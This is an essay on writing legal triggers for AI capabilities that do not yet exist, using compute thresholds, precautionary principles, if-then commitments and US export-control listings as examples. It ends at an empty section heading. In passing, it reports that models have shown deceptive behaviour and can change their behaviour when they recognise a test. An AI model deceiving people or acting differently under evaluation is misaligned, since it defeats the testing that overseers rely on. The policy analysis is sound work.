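# Writing regulatory triggers for AI capabilities that do not yet exist

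## What a regulatory trigger is, and why a future capability is hard to write into one

A regulatory trigger is the part of a law or regulation that determines when its duties begin. Most rules have one. For example, a US business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls outside one part of federal labour law and need not keep the records that larger firms keep. The Federal Reserve more closely scrutinizes US banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets. Firms and banks existed long before these rules, so the drafters could see roughly which ones a threshold would cover.

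Drafters of laws on artificial intelligence often lack that advantage. Legislators concerned about advanced AI worry largely about what later models may be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without a human operator. They want duties to begin when a model with such an ability appears or, preferably, shortly before. So they have to describe something nobody has built, in terms that a company can follow, a court can enforce, and changes in technology won't make inaccurate. The US government has faced a general version of this task since 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) required it to identify "emerging" technologies.

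### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger has six parts, though a statute may leave some of them unstated:

1. The thing under regulation. In AI this may be a model, the company that develops it, a product that contains it or a single export.
2. The quantity or quality that someone tests, such as the amount of computation that went into a model, or its skill at some task.
3. The line: a number, a description or a name on a list.
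4. The person or body that decides whether a case is over the line. It may be the developer, an agency, an outside tester or a court.
5. The moment of the test, which may come before training, after training or after release.
6. The consequence, which can be as light as a duty to file a report or as heavy as a ban.

A trigger is a threshold when its test compares a measured quantity with a set value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that gives entities above the value more scrutiny than those below it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on the most capable AI models. The report sorts the quantities a threshold can use into four families: properties of the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of making the model, properties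 of the finished model, and the model's impact once people use it.

All four families of trigger have precedents outside AI. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. The Clean Air Act requires permits for chemical plants that emit at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. Products for children twelve and under may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any accessible part. The European Union puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues warn against the first family because some of the most important AI developers have few employees. A headcount test would miss them while covering large companies in other industries that are only trying the technology out.

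The choice among the remaining families depends heavily on when anyone can know the answer, how settled the method of measurement is, and whether an outsider can check it. By Bommasani and colleagues' account, the main candidates compare as follows.

| Quantity | When the developer knows it | How settled the measurement is | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the total arithmetic operations used in training) | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly authoritative methods exist | Possibly the companies that run the computing facilities |
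| Results of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) | After training | No agreement yet on which tests to trust | Outside testers who repeat the evaluation |
| Number of users | After release | The developer may not know, above all when anyone can download the model | Whoever monitors the market |

The timing limits what a law can require, since a legislature cannot sensibly demand precautions with training data from a developer who learns only after release that the law applies. Who decides whether the law applies matters just as much. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether they were in scope, and to evidence of "widespread null compliance".

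### A proxy for a proxy

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a proxy. It is easy to measure and stands in for what the rule is meant to address. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes two substitutions, compute for capability and capability for risk.

The link from compute to capability rests on the observation that models tend to improve as developers spend more computation on training them. It weakens as developers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. The link from capability to risk is also loose, because risk depends partly on how a model is released. A model that is good at finding flaws in software poses a different level of risk inside a service that its maker monitors than as a file that anyone can download and alter, even though training it took the same amount of computation.

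Nested proxies of this kind tend to drift from their purpose. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A company that wants to avoid a duty has a reason to train its model just under the threshold. Once companies do that, whether a model crosses the threshold depends more on how careful its developer's accounting is than on how dangerous the model is.

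A trigger based on risk itself would in principle let a legislature leave out a model that is highly capable but demonstrably safe. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that risk is harder to measure than capability, and capability is harder to measure than compute. The harder measurements also come later. A drafter who moves from compute towards risk therefore gets closer to the real concern but has less certainty and less warning. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the purpose of the law and only then making concessions to what is practical. A law against misuse, for example, would test for the abilities that misusers want.

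A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses cases its drafters meant to cover, and over-inclusive when it covers cases they did not. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), a study of why technological change causes trouble for law, illustrates both with a ban on vehicles in a park. If the purpose is peace and clean air, the ban is over-inclusive for an imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise or fumes and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. It may be under-inclusive for a noisy, dirty hover car that passes above the park and not through it. Drafters often accept such errors on purpose because a short, clear rule is easier to apply, but new technology changes that trade-off after the rule is written.

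Two versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, guarded against opposite errors. The May 2024 version covered any model above a compute line, and also any model that used less computation but could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the line would have in 2024. The second test was meant to keep the definition from becoming under-inclusive as training grew more efficient. The final version dropped that test and required a model both to exceed the compute line and to cost more than $100 million to train. This protected against over-inclusion by excluding models that were cheap to train, even if they used a great deal of computation. Joining two tests with "or" widens a trigger, while joining them with "and" narrows it. Neither version guarded against both errors, and since computation keeps getting cheaper, the cost condition might in time have excluded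 models well above the compute line.

### Too vague or out of date

A trigger for a future capability can fail because a developer cannot tell, before acting, whether it applies. It can also fail because its wording stays clear but the danger shifts to something it does not cover. Bennett Moses gives the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of this second problem, obsolescence. Congress passed the act so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, and the act secured no payment for most of it.

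Broader wording can keep a rule from becoming obsolete, but it also makes the rule vaguer. Bennett Moses illustrates this with car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes on every car is clear, but it excludes any equally good system invented later. The law could instead require a car travelling at a given speed to stop within a given distance on a wet road. That treats all brakes alike, but it is unfair to a car that protects people in some other way, such as with a radar that warns of hazards early. A broader law could test for harmful collisions with stationary objects, but then vehicles that leave the ground would be a problem. Only a command as general as "preserve human life" would treat every future invention fairly, and no manufacturer could design a car to meet it. Bennett Moses advises writing the law in terms of the highest-level goal that still works in practice, but for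 AI capabilities that level is seldom obvious.

Lawyers discuss the same choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed the difference in economic terms and distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. People are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule may be simple or complicated. A longer definition is therefore not necessarily clearer.

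Rules and standards are both unattractive for a capability that does not yet exist. A good rule is hardest to write when there is nothing to examine. A standard avoids that difficulty by leaving the hard question for later, but if a court decides three years after a model's release that the model was too dangerous, the decision may clarify the law only after the damage is done.

Careful drafting can remove only some of this vagueness. Bennett Moses takes this distinction from the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Friedrich Waismann. Hart's examples were borderline cases that a drafter could settle in advance, such as whether roller skates are vehicles. Waismann argued that the world can always change in a way that makes a settled word doubtful. A legislator in 1800 had no reason to ask what "mother" meant. After in vitro fertilisation, one woman could supply the egg and another give birth, so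 a statute that gave custody to the mother no longer had a clear meaning.

Waiting for the facts can also make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control slows because people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it resist control. The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from Collingridge's work include keeping several technical options open and preferring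 decisions that people can correct if they turn out to be wrong. This suggests that making a trigger easy to change matters more than getting its first wording right.

A sceptic may argue that legislatures should not write such triggers at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that technological forecasting is too unreliable to legislate on, that early intervention brings hidden harms such as biased enforcement and industry capture of the regulator, and that the law "must not chase" technology however fast it moves. The point about forecasting is sound, and Bennett Moses largely shares it, but it counts more against an immediate ban than against a conditional duty, because a well-drawn trigger never operates if the capability never appears. The wording of a trigger can still depend on a forecast, however. A compute threshold is based on a guess that a dangerous ability will arrive at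 about that amount of computation, and if the guess is wrong, the duties fall on the wrong companies from the first day.

Bennett Moses instead argues that, because no wording can be both workable and robust to unforeseen developments, the legislature should state a fairly general aim and leave the operational detail to an agency with technical experts. Such an agency can usually amend a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Delegation limits the problem but does not remove it, because the grant of power has its own trigger, which can also go out of date. An agency with power over the safety of "vehicles", for example, has no authority over a later means of travel that is not a vehicle.

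### One concern, written four ways

Suppose someone drafting a trigger in 2023 is worried that a future model could break into computer networks unaided.

As an entry on a list, the trigger might read "software designed to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks automatically". A company can quickly check its products against this description. However, the entry would not cover a general-purpose model that gained that ability while being trained to write ordinary code, because nobody designed that model for intrusion.

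A compute threshold, such as "any model trained with more than 10^26 operations", would be clearer still. The figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But the threshold would miss a smaller, more efficiently trained model with the same hacking skill, and it would cover very large models that are bad at hacking.

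The drafter could describe the ability itself, for example as "any model that can take control of a defended company network without human help". Scholarship on law and technology supports this approach. Bennett Moses traces legal problems more to the new conduct that a technology makes possible than to the device itself, and *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) urges policymakers to examine how and when uses of AI bring about such changes. Executive Order 14110 included a similar description, "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". But someone still has to decide how well defended the network must be, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use. The description would also miss a model whose testers failed to bring out its full ability, and it would offer no protection against someone stealing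 a copy of the model before it was tested.

The remaining option is a catch-all clause, such as "any other model that poses a serious risk to the security of computer systems". Its wording covers every dangerous model of this kind, but in practice it would miss those whose developers sincerely think the risk is minor. The disagreement might come to light only when an agency or a court took the opposite view, possibly after a break-in.

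## How much evidence a precautionary rule should require before it applies

A developer and an agency can read the same test results and still disagree about whether a model "poses a serious risk", because the phrase doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Environmental regulators have argued over that question for decades. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that governments often disregarded dangers such as asbestos because nobody had proved a link to disease, and that proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Such cases helped give rise to precautionary principles, under which serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has shown that the harm is likely.

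### Precautionary principles as triggers

A precautionary principle is itself a trigger, because it attaches a consequence to a condition. In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity might cause the stated kind of harm, and the evidence for this reaches the stated level, the remedy applies. For AI, the harm might be an attack that cuts off a city's electricity. The knowledge condition might be a test in which a model took over a simulated company network, and the remedy might be an outside security review before release.

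In 1999, the philosopher Per Sandin separated four dimensions of the precautionary principle: the threat, how uncertain it is, the action, and the command, meaning whether the action is mandatory. The command is easy to overlook. One statute might allow an agency to suspend a model's release while another requires it to, even though the threat, the evidence and the action are identical in both. A timid or underfunded agency might never use a power that is optional.

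The best-known precautionary texts set very different requirements. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992, bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It does not specify which measures to take. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

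Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, sorted the many wordings into four versions, two weak and two strong.

| Version | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion (weak) | An activity poses a risk of substantial harm, but scientists are not certain of it | Regulators may act; uncertainty alone cannot stop them |
| Margin of safety (weak) | Scientists can name a level at which they have found or predicted no adverse effects | Regulators hold the activity below that level |
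| Best available technology (strong) | An activity has an uncertain potential for substantial harm, and its supporters cannot show that the risk is negligible | The operator must use the best available technology |
| Prohibition (strong) | The same as for best available technology | The activity may not go ahead |

The two strong versions of the precautionary principle differ only in the remedy, so a regulator would need no more evidence to ban an activity than to require a technical safeguard. Stewart rejected both versions. He held that uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity proceeds.

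A rule can instead impose stronger remedies as the evidence of harm gets stronger. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle and suggests that weak evidence of harm might support only further research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. A law written this way has several triggers, each with its own standard of evidence, rather than one standard for every duty.

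### The objection that strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. He reads them as requiring regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation also creates possible risks, so the principle forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. Both the strict limit and the lax one therefore posed a possible risk to health. Banning nuclear power involves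 a similar trade-off, since a country that does so may burn more coal. Long drug trials do too, because they keep good drugs from patients while protecting them from bad ones.

Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful anyway because they see only some of the risks. They tend to give more weight to the losses a new technology may bring than to the benefits they would forgo without it, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The same blind spot could affect a rule on AI and hacking, since delaying a model that finds software flaws also delays the people who would use it to fix them.

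Defenders reply that few real principles are as strong as the one Sunstein attacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the economist Alan Randall, that Sunstein's argument works only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle and if the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions require a severe harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel builds two requirements into the principle to guard against paralysis. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

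Steel first chooses a safety target, then the least demanding knowledge condition (the evidence of harm needed to apply the rule) that still yields consistent advice. A rule against any energy source that could conceivably cause a catastrophe would exclude both nuclear power and the coal that would replace it. Steel would raise the required evidence until the rule no longer excluded the remedy. The amount of evidence a rule should require therefore depends partly on how much harm the remedy might do.

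Steel also examined cases that critics had presented as excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had imposed no regulation. Where they had, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real hazards, by contrast, often caused serious and lasting damage. This is good evidence for narrow precautions that a government can withdraw, but weaker evidence for bans, because few of the cases involved one.

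According to Sunstein, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener warned that shifting the burden of proof to an activity's supporters could lead to overregulation, but endorsed the shift because those supporters are best placed to produce the information a regulator needs. This reasoning applies well to AI because a developer can test a model long before an outsider can. If the law treats a model as safe until someone proves otherwise, the developer has a reason not to test it for dangers.

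### How likely the harm has to be

When a probability of harm is available, simple arithmetic shows how high it must be for precaution to cost less than doing nothing. Suppose a harm would cost 1,000 units and a remedy that reliably prevents it costs 10. If the chance of harm is *p*, doing nothing costs 1,000 × *p* on average, so acting is cheaper when *p* is above 10/1,000, or 1%. If the remedy is a report that costs only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one chance in ten thousand.

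The second figure assumes that the report prevents the harm, which a report cannot do by itself. Someone has to read it and act. The fuller formula is

*p* = *C* / (*e* × *H*)

where *C* is the cost of the remedy, *H* is the cost of the harm and *e* is the share of cases in which the remedy works. If only one report in a hundred leads somebody to prevent the harm, *e* is 0.01 and the line goes back up to 1%, exactly where it stood for the remedy that cost a hundred times as much. A reporting duty deserves a low bar only if an agency has the staff and the powers to respond.

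A report can also save more than it costs by improving later decisions. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to carry a 4% chance of disaster or none. The average chance is 2%, so the regulator should impose the remedy that costs 10. If a report costing 0.1 would reveal which case is true, the regulator could order it first and impose the remedy only if the chance proved to be 4%. The expected cost would fall from 10 to 5.1, which is 0.1 for the report plus half of 10. Real reports are less revealing, but the example shows why both Stewart and Randall care about remedies that produce evidence.

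The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that options that can be undone have extra value when a decision-maker may learn more later. Felling a rainforest closes off every other use of it. Publishing a model as a file that anyone can copy is similarly hard to undo, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait, as with greenhouse gases, which build up in the atmosphere while governments gather evidence.

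### When nobody can give a probability

There are no past cases from which to estimate *p* for a capability that nobody has built. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but not assign them probabilities. Ignorance is worse still, because people cannot even list the outcomes. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein argues, against a standard view in economics, that Knight's uncertainty is real, and he suggests that AI may be a case of it.

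Treating every outcome as equally likely produces a figure that nothing in the evidence supports, and that changes if someone divides the possible outcomes differently. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls acting as though one knew the odds the "tuxedo fallacy", a reference to the casino, where the odds are known.

Another approach does without probabilities. The maximin rule tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it is too timid. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited it in 2006 to a "core" set of cases that meet four conditions:

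- People cannot know the probabilities, or know them only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's principle avoids paralysis because most everyday risks fail at least one of these conditions. The second, caring little about the potential gains, is the hardest to satisfy for AI, because many developers expect advanced models to cure diseases and anyone who shares that hope cares about the gains. Sunstein similarly warns, in his article on Knightian uncertainty, against eliminating the worst case when doing so would impose high costs or eliminate potential "miracles". *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's whole project, arguing that the varied precautions people take in navigation match common intuitions better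 than any single formula does.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein nonetheless defends a narrow precautionary principle, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without justification when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. And ordinary calculation may be impossible under uncertainty, as distinct from risk. His principle differs from the strong one mainly in its harm condition, which far fewer activities meet.

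Cautious people can reach opposite conclusions if they use different decision rules. Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water at −5. Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment (a dead lake and harmed animals) and −12 without it, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret instead compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight, and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Treating the lake needlessly falls short by 5, while leaving it untreated when the chemical would have saved it falls short by 7, so this rule favors treatment. A statute that only requires an agency to "take precautions"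 does not resolve such disagreements.

People often know something about a risk without being able to give it a precise probability. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, looks for a middle course between conventional risk assessment and the precautionary principle, using mathematical tools that do not demand precise probabilities where they would be inappropriate. A simple version uses a range. If experts agree only that the chance of a harm is between 0.05% and 5%, they could all support a remedy that is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.01%. They could still disagree about a remedy that is worthwhile only above 1%, because the true chance may be lower.

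Even then, some minimum of evidence is necessary. Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. The philosopher David Resnik would use scientific arguments to judge this, considering, for example, whether the feared mechanism is coherent and whether anything similar has happened before. For AI, this would separate a danger that testers have partly reproduced in a laboratory from one that someone has only imagined.

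### If-then commitments and the evidence dilemma

A rule can also make precaution depend on a future event, so that nobody has to estimate today how likely the event is. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) set out this approach. In its basic form, given in a later paper (Karnofsky, 2024), once a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y ready, delaying deployment if necessary until they are. Several leading developers had by then adopted voluntary safety frameworks along these lines.

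The main attraction of such a commitment is political, because people can accept it without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent. Someone who thinks capability X will never arrive expects the commitment to impose little burden, while someone who expects X next year gets a plan. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has noted that the idea closely resembles a proposal from scholars of "evidence-based" policy for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses.

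Critics doubt that anyone will keep if-then commitments. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* cites a paper in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers recommended such commitments, and it includes the retort that developers would "race to the brink" and hope they could stop there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines that in 2020 a reasonable person might have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and nobody paused. Because the 2020 commitment is imaginary, this doesn't show that developers would break a real one, but it does show what happens when a trigger has no agreed response. The post concedes that nobody knows which mitigations would be appropriate, and a regulator can't enforce a response that hasn't been agreed.

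The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. According to the law firm Wiggin, the report treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A conditional trigger suits this spread of forecasts better than a duty with a fixed starting date, because a triggered duty begins sooner if progress speeds up and never begins if progress stalls.

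But an if-then commitment only postpones the question of evidence. Someone still has to decide what shows that a model has capability X. One success in a hundred attempts might be enough, or testers might need to see the model succeed regularly. The evidence may also mislead. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that models can alter their behaviour when they recognise a test.

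A precautionary rule can produce false positives, which impose duties on harmless models, and false negatives, which let dangerous ones through. Researchers in pure science usually try harder to avoid false positives, because a false finding can mislead later work. Several philosophers argue that regulators should try harder to avoid false negatives, because wrongly declaring a substance safe can be disastrous.

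Toxicologists use a precautionary default, an assumption that regulators rely on until they have better information. They set an acceptable exposure for people by dividing the level that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. The drafter of an AI rule could similarly set the test score that triggers a duty well below the score that would signal real danger, or treat an untested model as having crossed the threshold until its developer tests it. Such a default determines who bears the burden while a model's capabilities are unknown, but it is not evidence of what the model can do.

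### The cost to innovation

Precaution has many opponents in AI policy. Kaivanto (2025) observes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that interest groups often invoke an "innovation principle" against it. In 2004, the American regulatory scholar John Graham argued that technology improves through trial and error, and that a rule against uncertain risks interrupts this process. Many inventions that made life safer were risky at first.

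AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk-management frameworks derived from the precautionary principle were a response to earlier "big data" systems and fit large language models badly. It recommends regulating specific applications case by case. Under this approach, a developer whose model only drafts emails would not have to follow rules meant for medical software. The approach works less well for abilities that nobody planned, such as hacking skill in a general-purpose model.

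The calculation can include lost innovation, because forgone benefits are part of the cost of a remedy. In the earlier example, a restriction cost 10 and was justified above a probability of 1%. If it also delayed benefits worth 50, the total cost would be 60 and the threshold would rise to 6%. A reporting duty delays little, so its threshold would hardly change. The innovation argument is therefore strongest against outright prohibitions, such as the proposed ban on superintelligence that Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, where Ball stressed experimentation and competition. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to test a model or report the results to an agency.

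### Four tests for a trigger

The scholarship on precaution supplies four tests for any rule about a capability that does not yet exist:

1. **Is the harm stated?** "Serious risk" leaves each reader to imagine a different harm. "An attack that cuts off a city's electricity" gives developers and courts the same one. A rule that uses a proxy should still identify the harm behind it, or nobody can tell when the proxy has stopped working.
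2. **Is the required evidence stated?** The rule should specify what counts, such as a test result, an expert judgement or an actual incident, and what happens when there is no evidence either way.
3. **Is the remedy proportionate?** Weak evidence can support a cheap duty that a government can easily withdraw. A ban or a long delay needs a stronger showing or a much larger harm, and a cheaper measure that would work as well should come first.
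4. **Does the rule survive its own standard?** The drafter should apply the rule's harm and knowledge conditions to its remedy. A ban on every technology that might endanger health fails if the ban might endanger health too. Even a reporting duty can fail, if the reports explain how to carry out an attack and the agency cannot keep them secret.

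## Listing technologies in advance: the US search for "emerging technologies" since 2018

A list is the simplest kind of trigger, because the duty applies to whatever the list names. Export controls have long worked this way. The US Commerce Control List describes civilian products that also have military uses, and a company that wants to export one checks the list to see whether it needs a licence. Most entries describe products that companies were already selling when officials wrote the entry.

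In August 2018 Congress ordered the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and to control their export. The order is in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), now 50 U.S.C. 4817. Most of the work fell to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS had to list a technology early enough for the control to matter, and describe it closely enough for an exporter to recognise it.

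### What section 1758 requires

Section 1758, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets out a procedure for listing technologies and leaves officials to decide what goes on the list. The President must establish a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. These agencies look for technologies that are essential to national security and not already in certain older groups of "critical technologies", such as weapons, nuclear equipment and items under multilateral export controls.

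The agencies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, the advice of technical committees, and what the government has learned from reviewing foreign investments. Congress also told one advisory committee to identify technologies that might be developed over the next five or ten years, which is the only forecast the section calls for.

For each candidate, the agencies must take three things into account:

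- how far other countries have developed the technology
- what a control might do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

The process must include a period for public comment, although US law exempts most export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Secretary must control it, either by regulation or, in the interim, by informing a particular company that it needs a licence. The Secretary can vary the strictness by destination, use and user, but must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. There are exceptions for published material, and the Secretary need not require licences for some ordinary business, such as contributing to an industry standard.

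The State Department must then propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of countries that agree to control the same items. The two most relevant here are the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. If the regime has not adopted the technology after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security still justifies a control that only the United States applies.

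BIS must report on its progress every 180 days, but the section sets no deadline for identifying technologies and does not define "emerging" or "foundational". The section is a weak trigger by the tests drawn from the scholarship on precaution, because it names no harm more specific than damage to national security and does not say how much evidence of that damage the agencies need. It does better on the remedy, because two of its three factors require officials to consider whether the control would work and how much it would harm American research.

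A listing also affects investment. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and defining emerging technologies subject to control for export* (2018) explained that it could force foreign investors to declare their stakes in companies that develop the technology. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens such deals for security risks, treats technologies listed under section 1758 as critical and can review even some minority investments in companies that make them. Wording that BIS writes for export controls can therefore make it harder for a start-up to raise money, which gives companies another reason to oppose broad definitions.

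### What BIS listed, and how long it took

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the search in November 2018 with a notice called *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice imposed no controls. It named 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and AI, and asked the public how to identify the technologies within them that mattered to national security. The AI category had 11 subfields, including computer vision and natural language processing. BIS explained that some technologies were missing from its lists because they were emerging and nobody had yet evaluated what they meant for national security.

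With that last entry, BIS identified an important field, one that produced ChatGPT four years later. But the name of a field cannot serve as a control. "Natural language processing" covers spelling checkers and translation apps as well as the most capable models, and BIS had no description that would separate them.

In August 2020 BIS published a similar notice on foundational technologies, but it never listed any technology as foundational. In May 2022, when it proposed controls on four marine toxins, it stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and began calling all of them "Section 1758 technologies". *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a set of slides by two BIS division directors, Gonzalez and Koren, explains that the new name was meant to streamline the work because ECRA defines neither term.

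The same slides, from early 2025, give a total of 47 Section 1758 controls, 46 of which came from agreements in the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group. The slides do not break the total down by rule, but the rules BIS published add up to 47 if each chemical counts as one control.

| Rule | What BIS listed | Controls | Time since the last public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Five technologies, including post-quantum cryptography and air-launch platforms for spacecraft | 5 | 5 months after Wassenaar members agreed |
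| January 2020 | Software for analysing geospatial imagery | 1 | No specific proposal came first |
| June 2020 | 24 chemical precursors and a type of chamber for growing cells | 25 | 4 months after Australia Group members agreed |
| October 2020 | Six technologies, including software for making advanced chip masks | 6 | 10 months after Wassenaar members agreed |
| October 2021 | Software for machines that synthesise DNA and RNA | 1 | 11 months after BIS proposed it |
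| August 2022 | Two semiconductor materials, chip-design software and a combustion technology for engines | 4 | 8 months after Wassenaar members agreed |
| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | 4 | 8 months after BIS proposed them |
| December 2024 | Automated peptide synthesisers | 1 | 27 months after BIS first asked for comments |

The total of 47 makes the programme look broader than it was, since more than half comes from a single rule on chemical ingredients. The times in the table are minimums, because they exclude any discussion before the public step. The table also includes only technologies that BIS eventually listed. BIS asked for comments on brain-computer interfaces in October 2021, for example, but had still not listed them when it made its count.

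In September 2024, BIS added controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor design and machines that print metal parts. These seem to fall outside the 47, because they did not come from a Wassenaar agreement and the count includes only one control that the United States adopted alone, in 2020. Several allied countries had introduced matching national controls, and BIS exempted exports to countries that did so.

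AI is almost absent from the record. The one AI entry among the 47, the imagery software, expired in January 2023. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that US controls had focused mainly on the hardware that runs AI, and that the few controls on AI software covered only niche products. The advisory committee on emerging technology planned to spend 2025 on manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum technology and space. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of the most advanced AI models by sending letters to their developer, without adding a list entry.

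The peptide synthesisers show how a candidate becomes an entry. These machines assemble peptides, short chains of the building blocks of proteins. Many peptides, including some toxins, were available only from living organisms, and officials worried that a machine could make them more simply and reliably. According to Gonzalez and Koren, an interagency committee reviewed the technology under six headings, including its maturity, its military or criminal uses, the size of the market and whether foreign companies sold it. The market was worth about $780 million in 2023, and firms in Britain and Sweden made similar machines, so BIS needed its partners to adopt the same control. The final entry covers synthesisers that are at least partly automated and can produce one millimole or more of a peptide at a time, two conditions that anyone can check in the machine's manual.

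In practice, the search for emerging technologies worked best on technologies that already existed, because almost every heading in that review applied only to existing products. Officials could ask which companies sold peptide synthesisers, how much the machines made and who else could supply them. For a model that might one day break into computer networks unaided, they would have had to leave most of those headings blank.

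### One entry in full: software that finds objects in satellite images

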